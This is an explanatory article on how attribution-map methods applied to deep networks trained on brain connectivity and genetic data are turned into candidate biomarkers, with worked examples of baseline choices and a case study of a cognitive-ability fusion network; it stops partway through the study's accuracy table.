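# Using attribution maps from deep networks to find biomarkers in brain imaging and genetic data

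## Background: brain connectivity, genetic variants and attribution maps

An attribution map gives each input to a trained neural network a score for how much it affected the network's output. Brain researchers have made many such maps since about 2017, mostly from networks trained on scans alone. In a smaller group of studies, researchers train a network on brain scans and genetic data from the same people, usually to predict a diagnosis or a test score, and then pick out the brain connections and genes with the highest attribution scores. They often present these as candidate biomarkers or as clues to how a disease works. Judging such proposals takes some knowledge of both kinds of data, the networks, and what regulators mean by "biomarker".

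### From a scan to a connectivity matrix

Functional MRI measures neural activity indirectly, through a signal that depends on oxygen in the blood and lags local activity by a few seconds. The scanner images the whole brain every second or so for several minutes. Each image consists of many thousands of small cubes, or voxels, and the scan produces a series of a few hundred measurements for each voxel.

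Software corrects the pictures for head movement and warps each brain to fit a standard template, so that a given voxel lies in roughly the same anatomical place in everyone. Researchers then lay an atlas over the template, which divides the brain into regions, and average the voxels within each region. That leaves one signal per region. For two regions i and j with signals s_i(t) and s_j(t), the usual measure of functional connectivity is the Pearson correlation:

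r_ij = Σ_t (s_i(t) − mean s_i)(s_j(t) − mean s_j) / √[Σ_t (s_i(t) − mean s_i)² · Σ_t (s_j(t) − mean s_j)²]

The value runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means the two signals rise and fall together. The connectivity matrix is a grid of the correlations between every pair of regions. It is symmetric, so n regions yield n(n − 1)/2 distinct values. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026), a survey of about 409 studies, describes one group that used an atlas of 116 regions, which gives 6,670 connections per person.

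The term "connection" can overstate what these numbers measure. Two regions can correlate with no nerve fibres running between them, because a third region drives both or because the person's head moved during the scan.

### Genotypes, linkage disequilibrium and GWAS

Most positions in the genome are the same in nearly everyone. A position where people differ, typically between two of the four DNA letters, is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. People inherit one copy of each chromosome from each parent (the sex chromosomes aside), so a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a chosen letter at each SNP. A laboratory chip reads several hundred thousand SNPs at once, and a person's genotype is stored as a vector of these counts.

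The APOE gene on chromosome 19, for example, comes in three forms, E2, E3 and E4, which make six possible pairs. According to *Biomarkers* by UsAgainstAlzheimer's, the E4 form raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and lowers the age at which it begins. At the SNP rs429358, the letter C marks the E4 form, so someone with the pair E3/E3 has the code 0, someone with E3/E4 has 1, and someone with E4/E4 has 2.

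Entries in this vector are not independent. When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, the two copies of a chromosome exchange a few long stretches of DNA. An exchange seldom falls between two variants that sit close together, so the pair can be inherited together for many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. It lets researchers save money by measuring one variant as a stand-in for its neighbours. It also makes it harder to tell which variant affects a trait, because the variant's neighbours will correlate with the trait too. For example, the gene TOMM40 lies next to APOE, and some of its variants are more common in people with Alzheimer's disease largely because they are often inherited with E4.

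The standard way to search the genome is a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. For each variant, researchers fit a regression of the trait on the variant's count (0, 1 or 2), adjusting for age, sex and ancestry, and test whether the slope differs from zero. A million tests at the ordinary 5% level would produce about 50,000 false positives, so researchers divide 0.05 by a million and require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A variant that passes marks a stretch of the genome associated with the trait, but the test does not identify which variant in that stretch is responsible. Because it tests variants one at a time, it also will not find an effect that appears only when variants occur in combination.

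That last limit is one reason to bring in a neural network. Another is that a GWAS doesn't show what a variant does in the brain. A scan measures something closer to the symptoms, but connectivity changes with age, medication and sleep, while a genotype is fixed at conception. Researchers hope that a network given both kinds of data, called a fusion network, will predict better than a network given only one, and will find links between particular variants and particular connections. The survey by Rahman and colleagues includes fusion studies of cognitive ability, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease.

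### Networks and their maps

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights step by step until the outputs come close to the known labels. In a convolutional network, the early layers slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the input. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. Later layers apply further filters to the feature maps, and the last layers turn the result into a score for each class, such as "patient" and "healthy".

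Rahman and colleagues list the assumptions behind convolutional networks: adjacent values are related, the same filter is useful at every position, and large patterns consist of smaller ones. Brain images fit these assumptions well. Connectivity matrices fit them less well, because which rows are adjacent depends only on the order in which the atlas lists its regions. Genotypes fit them partly, since adjacent variants correlate, but there is little reason for the sequence 0, 2, 1 to mean the same thing on chromosome 3 as on chromosome 19.

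Researchers compute attribution maps to help explain a trained network's scores. If the input x is a list of d numbers and F_c(x) is the score for class c, the map is a list of d values, one per input. For a fusion network, the map has a value for each connection and each variant. Some methods estimate how the output would change if an input changed slightly, some blank out part of the input and run the network again, and others divide the output among the inputs by a fixed rule. Each map is computed for one person, and studies commonly average the maps of many people to describe a group.

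In *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a systematic review of 75 studies, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) give several reasons for wanting maps. Clinicians can use them to check a prediction and explain it to a patient. Developers can use them to catch a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Scientists can use them to test ideas about which brain regions take part in a disease. Maps are at least suited to checking and debugging, which concern the model. The scientific use involves a claim about patients, so the same scores have to meet a much higher standard.

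The counts in the survey by Rahman and colleagues give an idea of which methods researchers use. They add up to more than 409 because one study may use several methods.

| Method | What it does, in brief | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Weights a convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients and stretches the sum over the input | 160 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Passes the output score backwards through the layers by fixed sharing rules | 58 |
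| SHAP | Divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory | 52 |
| Occlusion | Covers part of the input and measures the change in output | 50 |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes a gradient but drops negative values on the way back | 39 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline input and the real one | 35 |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input | 21 |
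| Gradients | Measures the output's sensitivity to a small change in each input | 18 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input | 13 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input | 8 |

Rahman and colleagues found that researchers mostly chose their attribution method arbitrarily or heuristically, so Grad-CAM's lead in use is not evidence of its quality. They think it is more popular than its limitations justify, in part because its maps are coarse. Integrated Gradients has a firmer theoretical basis but far fewer users. Most of the work concerns MRI, and Alzheimer's disease is the most common subject.

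Attribution maps are hard to check because, as Munroe and colleagues note, researchers usually have no true map to compare them with. Many compare their maps with earlier publications instead, and Rahman and colleagues list 21 studies that relied mainly on intuition, hypotheses or previous findings.

### What a biomarker is

Papers on attribution maps often use "biomarker" to mean little more than "feature with a high score". The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gives a stricter definition: a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal biological process, a disease process, or a response to an exposure or treatment. Measures of how a patient feels or functions are not biomarkers.

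The glossary has seven categories of biomarker. A susceptibility or risk biomarker indicates who may develop a disease they do not yet have. A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease, and a prognostic one indicates how likely a later event, such as a relapse, is in people who already have it. A predictive biomarker identifies people more likely than others to be helped or harmed by a treatment or exposure. Doctors measure a monitoring biomarker repeatedly to follow a condition. A response biomarker shows that a treatment or exposure has had a biological effect, and a safety biomarker shows that it is toxic.

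The developer has to state a biomarker's context of use as well as its category. FDA's *Context of Use* gives the usual form, which is the category followed by the purpose in drug development. One of its examples is a predictive biomarker for enrolling asthma patients who are more likely to respond to a new therapy. Analytical validation then establishes that the test measures accurately and consistently, and clinical validation establishes that the result identifies or predicts what it should.

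Few candidate biomarkers complete the FDA's formal process, called qualification. As of 1 January 2026, the FDA had qualified 11 biomarkers in total, with 63 projects in development (FDA, 2026). Qualification covers only drug development, and doctors rely on many biomarkers that never went through it, so the total reflects how demanding the process is rather than how many biomarkers are useful.

### Five claims about a high-scoring feature

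Between a high score and a biomarker lie several separate claims, and a paper can slide from one to another without new evidence. In rough order of strength they are:

1. The model's output depends on this input.
2. The input carries information about the trait.
3. The association holds in other people.
4. The feature is a cause of the trait.
5. The feature is useful as a biomarker.

Suppose a fusion network separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people of the same age. Its attribution map gives high scores to the APOE variant rs429358 and to the connection between the left hippocampus and the posterior cingulate cortex. The hippocampus is needed for forming memories, and the posterior cingulate cortex is near the back of the brain's inner surface.

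An attribution map is direct evidence only for claim 1. Researchers can test that claim by lowering the connection's value from 0.5 to 0.1, or changing the variant's count from 0 to 2, and checking whether the model's output changes. The map can be wrong even about this claim. Munroe and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how well a map reflects the inner workings of its model, and one common test is to remove the highest-scoring features and measure how far performance falls. A map that passes still describes only one model, and a second network that was trained on the same people and is just as accurate may depend on other connections.

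Claim 2 is that, in the data, the connection differs between patients and healthy people, or at least adds something to what the other inputs already reveal. For E4, the claim is that the variant is more common among patients. A network can depend on an input even when this claim is false, for instance because it has memorised chance patterns in a small sample. Rahman and colleagues describe an autism study in which the ten highest-scoring connections did not differ significantly between the autistic and comparison groups. Those connections might still matter in combination, or the sample might have been too small to show a difference, but the attribution map could not show whether they were informative. A network may also ignore an informative input, for instance when two neighbouring variants carry the same information and it uses only one.

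To test claim 3, the researchers need new participants, preferably from another hospital and scanned on another machine. If most of the patients came from one site and most of the healthy volunteers from another, the hippocampal connection may only reflect which scanner was used, in which case the association won't appear in data from other sites. Researchers have replicated the link between E4 and Alzheimer's disease in many cohorts, although its strength varies with ancestry.

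A difference in the connection could reappear in every new cohort without being a cause of memory loss. People with dementia tend to move more during a scan, and movement alters the measured correlations, so the difference could be an artefact. It could also be real but a consequence of the disease, as dying neurons weaken the signal. Showing that the connection contributes to memory loss would take an intervention, such as stimulating one of the regions. Genotype avoids the problem of reverse causation because disease does not change the DNA a person inherited. Linkage disequilibrium is still a problem, since the association alone cannot separate rs429358 from its neighbours in TOMM40. The case for rs429358 is that it changes the protein APOE encodes and that the E4 protein behaves differently in cells and animals.

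Claim 5 does not strictly require claim 4. For example, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists haemoglobin A1c, a blood measure, as a diagnostic biomarker for type 2 diabetes, even though it is a result of high blood sugar and not a cause. Claim 5 does require a stated use and evidence of performance in that use. APOE variants meet this requirement, and the group lists them as susceptibility/risk biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. This does not justify using them for diagnosis, since many carriers of the E4 variant never develop the disease.

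The hippocampal connection would need a fixed atlas and scanning protocol, so that two hospitals measuring the same person get nearly the same number. It would also need testing in the population where doctors plan to use it, because what a positive result means depends strongly on how common the disease is. Suppose a cut-off on the connection correctly flags 90% of patients and clears 90% of healthy people. In a research sample where half the people are patients, 90% of those flagged have the disease. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred has it, about 8% of those flagged do.

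## How a network trained on scans and genotypes yields a map

A fusion network usually starts with two branches, one for the scan and one for the genotype. Each branch converts its input into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and a later step combines the two lists. Researchers compute the attribution map after training, but how they combined the branches limits what a high score in the map can mean.

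### Fusion by correlation

The oldest approach is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Put everyone's connections in a table X1, with one row per person, and their variants in a table X2. CCA finds a weight for every connection (the list u1) and for every variant (the list u2). Multiplying a person's values by the weights and adding up gives one number from the scan and one from the genotype. CCA picks the weights that make these two numbers correlate as strongly as possible across people:

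maximise corr(X1u1, X2u2)

CCA can then find further pairs of weights that pick up weaker correlations. Because it uses only weighted sums, it misses effects that appear only when variants occur together. It also overfits easily. If there are more connections than people, some choice of weights will usually give a perfect correlation even in random data, so researchers have to restrict the weights or reduce the number of inputs first.

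Deep CCA passes each table through a neural network, giving features Z1 = f1(X1) and Z2 = f2(X2), and applies CCA to the features. Training adjusts both networks to raise the total correlation, which *Canonical Correlation Guided Deep Neural Network* (2024) gives as the sum of the largest singular values of the matrix

R = Σ11^(−1/2) Σ12 Σ22^(−1/2)

Here Σ12 holds the covariances between scan features and genotype features, while Σ11 and Σ22 hold the covariances within each set. The outer factors remove differences in scale and correlations between features in the same set. Each singular value of R is the correlation between one combination of scan features and its matching combination of genotype features.

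Nothing in this objective refers to the trait. If people of different ancestry mostly had their scans at different hospitals, for example, ancestry would show up in the genotypes and the scanner in the images, and deep CCA could find a strong correlation that has nothing to do with disease. Hu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable multimodal fusion networks reveal mechanisms of brain cognition*, describe a remedy from their earlier work, deep collaborative learning. With Y as the trait, it trains the two networks to

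maximise ‖R‖_tr − min_β1 ‖Y − Z1β1‖² − min_β2 ‖Y − Z2β2‖²

The first term is the sum of the singular values of R, which is the total correlation again. The second is the squared error left when a linear regression predicts the trait from the scan features, and the third is the same error for the genotype features. Since the errors lower the combined score, each branch has to keep information about the trait.

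Hu and colleagues write that this guarantees trait-related associations, which seems too strong. One feature in each branch could predict the trait while another pair of features tracks ancestry and scanner. The second pair would still raise the total correlation, and it would not increase the regression error because the regressions can give it a weight of zero.

Their newer network, gCAM-CCL, has a different objective, because estimating the total correlation takes a large batch of people at every training step. Let p_c be the probability that the scan branch gives to class c, and q_c the probability from the genotype branch. Let y_c be 1 for the person's true class and 0 otherwise. For two branches, the general form of their loss for one person is

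−½ Σ_c y_c (log p_c + log q_c) − ½ Σ_c (p_c log q_c + q_c log p_c)

Training minimizes this loss. The term with y_c falls as each branch gives the true class a higher probability. The other term falls as the branches give high probability to the same class. The branches therefore have to predict the same class, but their features need not correlate in any finer way.

Suppose the APOE variant E4 and a weak hippocampal connection are both more common in patients than in healthy people, but are unrelated within each group. The imaging and genetic branches could both predict well and agree with each other, and both inputs could score high. Finding them together in the map would not be evidence that E4 acts through that connection.

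### Concatenation and cross-attention

A simpler option is to concatenate the branches' features, which means placing them end to end. *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* (Dolci, Cruciani and colleagues, 2025) uses three branches, for grey matter, functional connectivity and genetic variants. Each produces 100 features, and three more layers classify the combined list of 300. This final stage of training minimises only the classification error. The later layers can learn that a variant matters only alongside a certain pattern in the scan, but they don't have to, and the network may end up relying mostly on one branch.

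Cross-attention combines the data earlier, by computing a weight for each pairing of a genetic input with a brain region. Wang, Jacokes and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Imaging-Genetics Associations Related to a Neurological Disorder*, first reduce the genotype to scores for 177 biological pathways, which are sets of genes that work together. A gene's score is the sum of its variants' counts, each multiplied by an effect size from an earlier GWAS, and a pathway's score is the sum over its genes. The scans are structural, with four measurements, such as volume and thickness, for each region. The network then computes

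A = SoftSign(ReLU(QKᵀ / C))

Each row of Q is a list of numbers for one pathway, and each row of K is a list for one region. Their product is large where the two lists match. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, C is a constant, and SoftSign, which is x/(0.5 + x), maps the result to between 0 and 1. Most attention layers use softmax, which makes each row of weights add up to 1. Wang and colleagues avoided it so that an irrelevant pathway could have low weights for every region. The network then multiplies A by a third table V, which also comes from the regions, and passes AV to a classifier.

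So far there is little evidence that the choice between cross-attention and concatenation makes much difference to accuracy. *An imaging and genetic-based deep learning network for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* reports 93.04% with cross-attention and 92.40% with concatenation. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 158 people, in which case the difference would be one more person classified correctly.

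### Gradients, and a model small enough to work by hand

Most attribution methods start from the gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to make maps of photographs. The score for input j is

∂F_c(x)/∂x_j

This is the rate at which the output for class c changes as input j changes and everything else stays fixed.

Take a model with two variants, where x1 and x2 are the counts of a risk letter, and the output is

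F(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The output is 0 for anyone with at most one copy in total, and rises by 1 with each further copy. A person with one copy of each, at (1, 1), has an output of 1. A small increase in either count raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient there is (1, 1).

Using the gradient as a map assumes that the model is close to linear over the differences that matter. Genotypes strain this assumption because people carry whole copies of a variant, so the differences between them are never very small. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input model that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output of 1 is due entirely to the input. A dominant variant follows the same pattern, since one copy has the full effect and a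 second adds nothing. A plain gradient would therefore miss the variant's effect in people with two copies.

Blanking out inputs one at a time can fail in a similar way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a model in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero.

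Raw gradients in a fusion network are also hard to compare because their units differ. The gradient for a connection is the change in output per unit of correlation, and the gradient for a variant is the change per allele copy. People often differ by a whole copy but seldom by a whole unit of correlation, so ranking connections and variants together by raw gradient would favour the connections.

Multiplying each gradient by the input's value turns a sensitivity into something closer to a contribution. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reaches much the same result by sharing the output score backwards through the layers. In its basic form, unit i receives from the units j above it

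R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

where w_ij is the weight between them and z_j is the total input to unit j, including its constant term. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that if every unit's response is made of straight-line pieces, as with ReLU, this equals the gradient times the input. In the small model both methods give (1, 1), which adds up to 2 although the output is 1, and the constant −1 accounts for the difference. A variant with a count of 0 always scores zero under either method, however much the model depends on it. Later versions of LRP have other sharing rules, so a paper needs to state which it used.

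### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a convolutional layer inside the network, not at the input. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map M^k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the Z positions in that map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂F_c/∂M^k_ij

The map is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

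L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k M^k)

Software stretches L to the size of the input. This assumes that a position in the feature map corresponds to a place in the input, and that one weight per feature map is enough for all positions. Both assumptions are reasonable for photographs. But if a 33 by 33 feature map is stretched over a 264 by 264 connectivity matrix, each value covers a block of 64 connections that have little in common except that the atlas lists their regions next to each other.

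Hu and colleagues changed the formula by setting negative gradients to zero before averaging them, to filter out evidence for the other class. For example, a feature map whose gradient is +1 at half its positions and −1 at the other half has a weight of 0 in the original method and 0.5 in theirs.

Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), gives a value for every input without any stretching. It computes a gradient backwards through the network with an extra condition at each ReLU unit. An ordinary gradient passes through the unit only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the backward signal itself to be positive:

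signal passed back = signal received, if unit input > 0 and signal received > 0; otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it can miss inputs that lower the output. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical, which is a serious fault if the aim is to tell patients from healthy people. Their solution, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, position by position. An input then needs a high value in both, so the coarse Grad-CAM map makes the result specific to a class and the sharper map adds detail. The product cannot restore inputs that guided backpropagation dropped. For connectivity data, it also still depends on atlas order, because a connection needs the right neighbours to score high in the Grad-CAM map.

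### Comparing a person with a baseline

Integrated Gradients answers the problem of flat stretches by comparing the input x with a chosen baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score for input j as

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the person's input, then multiplies the average for each feature by how far that feature moved. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the network's output for the person minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the average using 20 to 300 points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to this difference.

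For the person at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α). In the first half of the line, x1 + x2 is below 1, so the output is flat and both gradients are 0. In the second half, both gradients are 1. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 1 in each count gives scores of (0.5, 0.5). With a baseline of (1, 0), the first count doesn't change, so it scores 0. The second count changes by 1 and its gradient is 1 along the whole line, so it scores 1.

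DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces the average gradient with a single large step. For each unit it records the change Δ from a reference input, which is the same idea as a baseline. It divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input to get a multiplier,

m = Δy / Δx

and multiplies these ratios back through the layers, much as ordinary backpropagation multiplies gradients. In the small model with reference (0, 0), the sum x1 + x2 − 1 goes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, and the output goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0.5 and the scores are again (0.5, 0.5), from one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can have different DeepLIFT maps, and the same is true of LRP. Integrated Gradients does not have this problem.

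Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the credit for an interaction differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and actual values of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley rule, on which SHAP is based, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, averages each input's effect over every order, and gives half the credit to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. When two variants have an effect only together, that choice determines whether one gene or two end up on the list.

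### A genotype has no neutral baseline

The choice of baseline matters more for genotypes than for photographs. In the small model, Integrated Gradients assigns the same person very different scores depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | Whom it describes | Output at baseline | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Someone with no copies | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | Someone with one copy, at the first variant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
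| (1, 1) | Someone with the same genotype | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | Someone with two copies at both | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Every row is correct. Each explains the difference between this person and a different imaginary one.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. The baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have an output of exactly zero, so the first condition doesn't decide between them. The second condition can't really be met, because a count of 0 means that the person has two copies of the other letter, not that DNA is absent.

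The meaning of an all-zero baseline therefore depends on which letter the laboratory chose to count. If it had counted the other one, 0 and 2 would swap places, and the all-zero baseline would describe the person in the last row of the table. The scores would change from 0.5 each to −1 each, for the same person and the same predictions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) includes the property that scores stay the same if the input, baseline and model are all rescaled together, as when a model switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius. That property does not apply here, because a researcher who uses zero under both codings has not converted the baseline.

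Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, use each variant's most common genotype in the training data as the baseline. Recoding the variant does not change which genotype this is, and comparing against it shows how a person differs from what is typical. When the counted letter is the rarer one, this baseline is usually zero anyway. If people pair up at random with respect to the variant, it differs from zero only when the rarer letter makes up more than a third of all copies. However, anyone with the most common genotype at a variant scores exactly zero there. At the E4 variant, people without E4 would get no score, even if the model lowers their predicted risk for lacking it. The most common genotype also varies with ancestry.

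Dolci and colleagues used random Gaussian noise as the baseline for variants. Noise is a defensible uninformative baseline for photographs, but for genotypes it produces fractional and negative allele counts, which were absent from the training data. The map also changes with each new draw of noise. Averaging over many baselines would make the scores more stable, and real people's genotypes seem a better source of baselines than noise. Gradient SHAP takes roughly this approach, drawing baselines from a chosen set, computing gradients at points between each baseline and the person's data, and averaging the results.

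For functional connectivity, Dolci and colleagues used a baseline of all zeros. A correlation of zero has a natural meaning, but a brain in which no two regions correlate is not typical. A connection that is strong in everybody can score high just because it is far from zero, so an average healthy person's connectivity would be a better baseline for a question about disease.

### SmoothGrad and attention weights

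SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies of the input has the formula

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M(x + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

M can be the plain gradient or another method's map. *SmoothGrad* (2017) combined smoothing with Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Smoothing helps where the gradient changes abruptly. In the small model, a person at (1, 0) is at the corner where the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. About half of the noisy copies fall on each side, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.5 for both variants.

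*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the usual advice is to set σ at 10–20% of the input's range. For counts from 0 to 2, that is 0.2 to 0.4 copies, and about half the noisy versions of a 0 or a 2 fall outside the possible range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range samples as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps of photographs. The problem should be worse with genotypes, because most counts are at one end of the range. SmoothGrad still helped in Reynolds and Pan's tests, though, which a later section describes.

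With cross-attention, researchers can read the matrix A as a map of which pathways go with which brain regions, without further calculation. But the weights are only one step in the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that attention gives an incomplete picture when information can also reach the output by other routes. This is less of a problem for the network of Wang and colleagues, because its classifier receives only the product AV. Even there, a large weight has little effect if the region's row in V is close to zero or the classifier's output barely depends on the result. The weights also have no sign, so they cannot separate evidence for a disease from evidence against it.

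### From one person's scores to a group's list

The steps that turn individual maps into a group's list of connections or genes can change the list as much as the choice of attribution method does.

One decision is what to do with the sign. If a variant scores +0.5 in half the people and −0.5 in the rest, the average is 0 and the variant disappears, whereas the average of the absolute values is 0.5. Reynolds and Pan rank variants by the average absolute score,

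S_j = (1/N) Σ_i |A_ij|

where A_ij is the score of variant j in person i. This keeps variants that raise the output in some people and lower it in others, but loses the direction of the effect. Together with a commonest-genotype baseline, it also favours common variants. If the rarer letter makes up 5% of copies, about 90% of people have none and score zero, so even a large effect in the others shrinks when averaged.

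Researchers also choose whose maps to average. Dolci and colleagues displayed average maps for correctly classified people in the test set, separately for each class. This shows more clearly how the model reaches correct predictions, but it leaves out the people the model misclassified, so a feature behind many wrong predictions could look more reliable than it is.

Dolci and colleagues then kept only the inputs whose absolute scores were above a percentile cut-off, which was the 99.5th for voxels, the 98th for connections and the 65th for variants. They said the cut-offs differed because the input sizes did. With 1,378 connections and 565 variants, that leaves roughly 28 connections and 198 variants, and for the gene analysis they kept only variants with positive scores. A percentile cut-off fixes the length of the list in advance, so it would also return about 28 connections from a network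 trained on shuffled diagnoses. A GWAS threshold, by contrast, can return no variants at all.

Another rule keeps every input that scores above a set fraction of the highest score. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% to draw boxes around objects in photographs, and Hu and colleagues used 5% for connections and variants. The length of the list can vary under this rule, but it depends heavily on the highest score, because a single extreme score raises the threshold for every other input.

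Hu and colleagues added a requirement that an input pass in more than 70% of people. This removes one-off results, but it also removes anything that matters only in a minority of patients, as many risk variants do. With some baselines, the requirement is also impossible to meet. Under random mating, at least 44% of people have the most common genotype at any variant. If that genotype is the baseline, they all score zero, so no variant can pass a 70% rule. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem because they used Grad-CAM, which has no baseline.

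Wang and colleagues averaged the attention matrices within each group, patients and healthy people, then summed each pathway's weights over all brain regions and kept the pathways that ranked in the top seven for both groups. The overlap between groups is partly a product of the training objective, which penalized differences between patients' and healthy people's pathway totals, so it is weaker evidence of stability than it would otherwise be.

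## A study of cognitive ability: from map to brain regions and genes

Hu and colleagues trained their fusion network, gCAM-CCL, on brain scans and genotypes from young people in Philadelphia, then used its attribution maps to propose why some of them score higher than others on a school-achievement test. They published the size of every layer and the full variant lists, so readers can work out how detailed the maps could have been. A preprint came out in 2020, and the journal version followed in *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* in 2021.

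### The scans and the test score

The data come from the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, a study of more than 9,000 people aged 8 to 21 who had received care at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. About 1,600 of them had brain scans. *A simple permutation‐based test of intermodal correspondence* reports that all the scans were done on the same scanner, so differences between machines can't explain the results. Hu and colleagues used data from 854 people.

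Hu and colleagues chose one of the cohort's three kinds of functional scan, the one made during an n-back task, which tests working memory. The person watches a series of pictures and responds when the current picture matches the one shown n steps earlier. The scan lasts 11.6 minutes and yields 231 images, one every three seconds. They excluded people whose heads moved more than 2 mm, divided the brain into 264 regions, and correlated every pair of regions, which gives 34,716 distinct connections. The network receives these as an image of 264 by 264 values, in which each connection appears twice, once on either side of the diagonal.

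The label is a score on the Wide Range Achievement Test (WRAT), which Hu and colleagues describe as a measure of comprehensive cognitive ability that includes reading, comprehension and mathematics. However, Robinson, Kirby and colleagues (2014), in *The genetic architecture of pediatric cognitive abilities in the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort*, report that this cohort's test battery included only the WRAT's reading items. The reading score is still a reasonable stand-in for verbal ability, since Robinson and colleagues estimated that the genetic influences on it and on language reasoning overlap almost completely, but it is a poorer stand-in for cognition in general.

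Hu and colleagues compared the top fifth of scores with the bottom fifth and left out the middle 60%. *Interpretable multimodal deep learning* (2024), by the study's senior author, Yu-Ping Wang, gives the two ranges as 114–145 and 55–89. Leaving out the middle makes the task easier, because nobody in the data is close to the dividing line, and the accuracy doesn't carry over to an average teenager. It also shrinks the sample. Munroe and colleagues list 854 subjects for the study, but two fifths of that is about 342.

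### From 313,000 variants to 750

The cohort's genotypes came from three kinds of chip, which had about 313,000 variants in common. After quality checks, Hu and colleagues kept only variants inside genes, which left 98,804 variants in 14,131 genes.

Hu and colleagues cut the variants down to 750 using GTEx, a public database of gene activity in 53 kinds of tissue. Some variants are associated with a gene's activity, so people with more copies of one letter tend to make more or less of the gene's product. They chose 108 variants that had such an association in all 13 of the database's brain-related tissues. The rest came from the 100 genes most active in the brain.

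This selection did not use the test scores, so it can't have inflated the accuracy. But any list drawn from these 750 will consist largely of genes active in the brain, whatever the network has learned. This matters for the pathway results in a later section.

The selection also leaves out most of the genetic signal. Using 7.6 million variants, Robinson and colleagues estimated that common variants together account for 43% of the variation in the reading score among 3,689 white non-Hispanic members of the cohort. They also found that general cognitive performance in the cohort was highly polygenic, meaning that very many variants each have a tiny effect. There is little reason to expect 750 variants chosen for brain activity to account for much of that 43%, or any one of them to stand out in a few hundred people.

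### The network and its accuracy

The imaging branch has four convolutional layers. The first three shrink the image from 264 by 264 to 132 by 132, then 33 by 33, then 11 by 11, and the fourth turns the result into 64 features. The genetic branch slides filters 31 variants wide along the list of 750, shrinks it to 120 positions and then to 15, and also ends in 64 features. Based on the layer sizes, the two branches have about 318,000 weights in total. Hu and colleagues trained on 70% of the data, about 240 people. They report that the network overfitted, so they stopped training early and randomly switched off some units during training.

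They used another 15% of the data to choose settings and the last 15% to measure performance. The table gives their results for gCAM-CCL and seven alternatives. Sensitivity here is the share of the low-scoring group that the classifier identified correctly, and specificity is the corresponding share of the high-scoring group.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
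| gCAM-CCL | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.716 |
| Same fusion network, random forest as final classifier | 0.742 | 0.767 | 0.701 |
| Same fusion network, support vector machine as final classifier | 0.739 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
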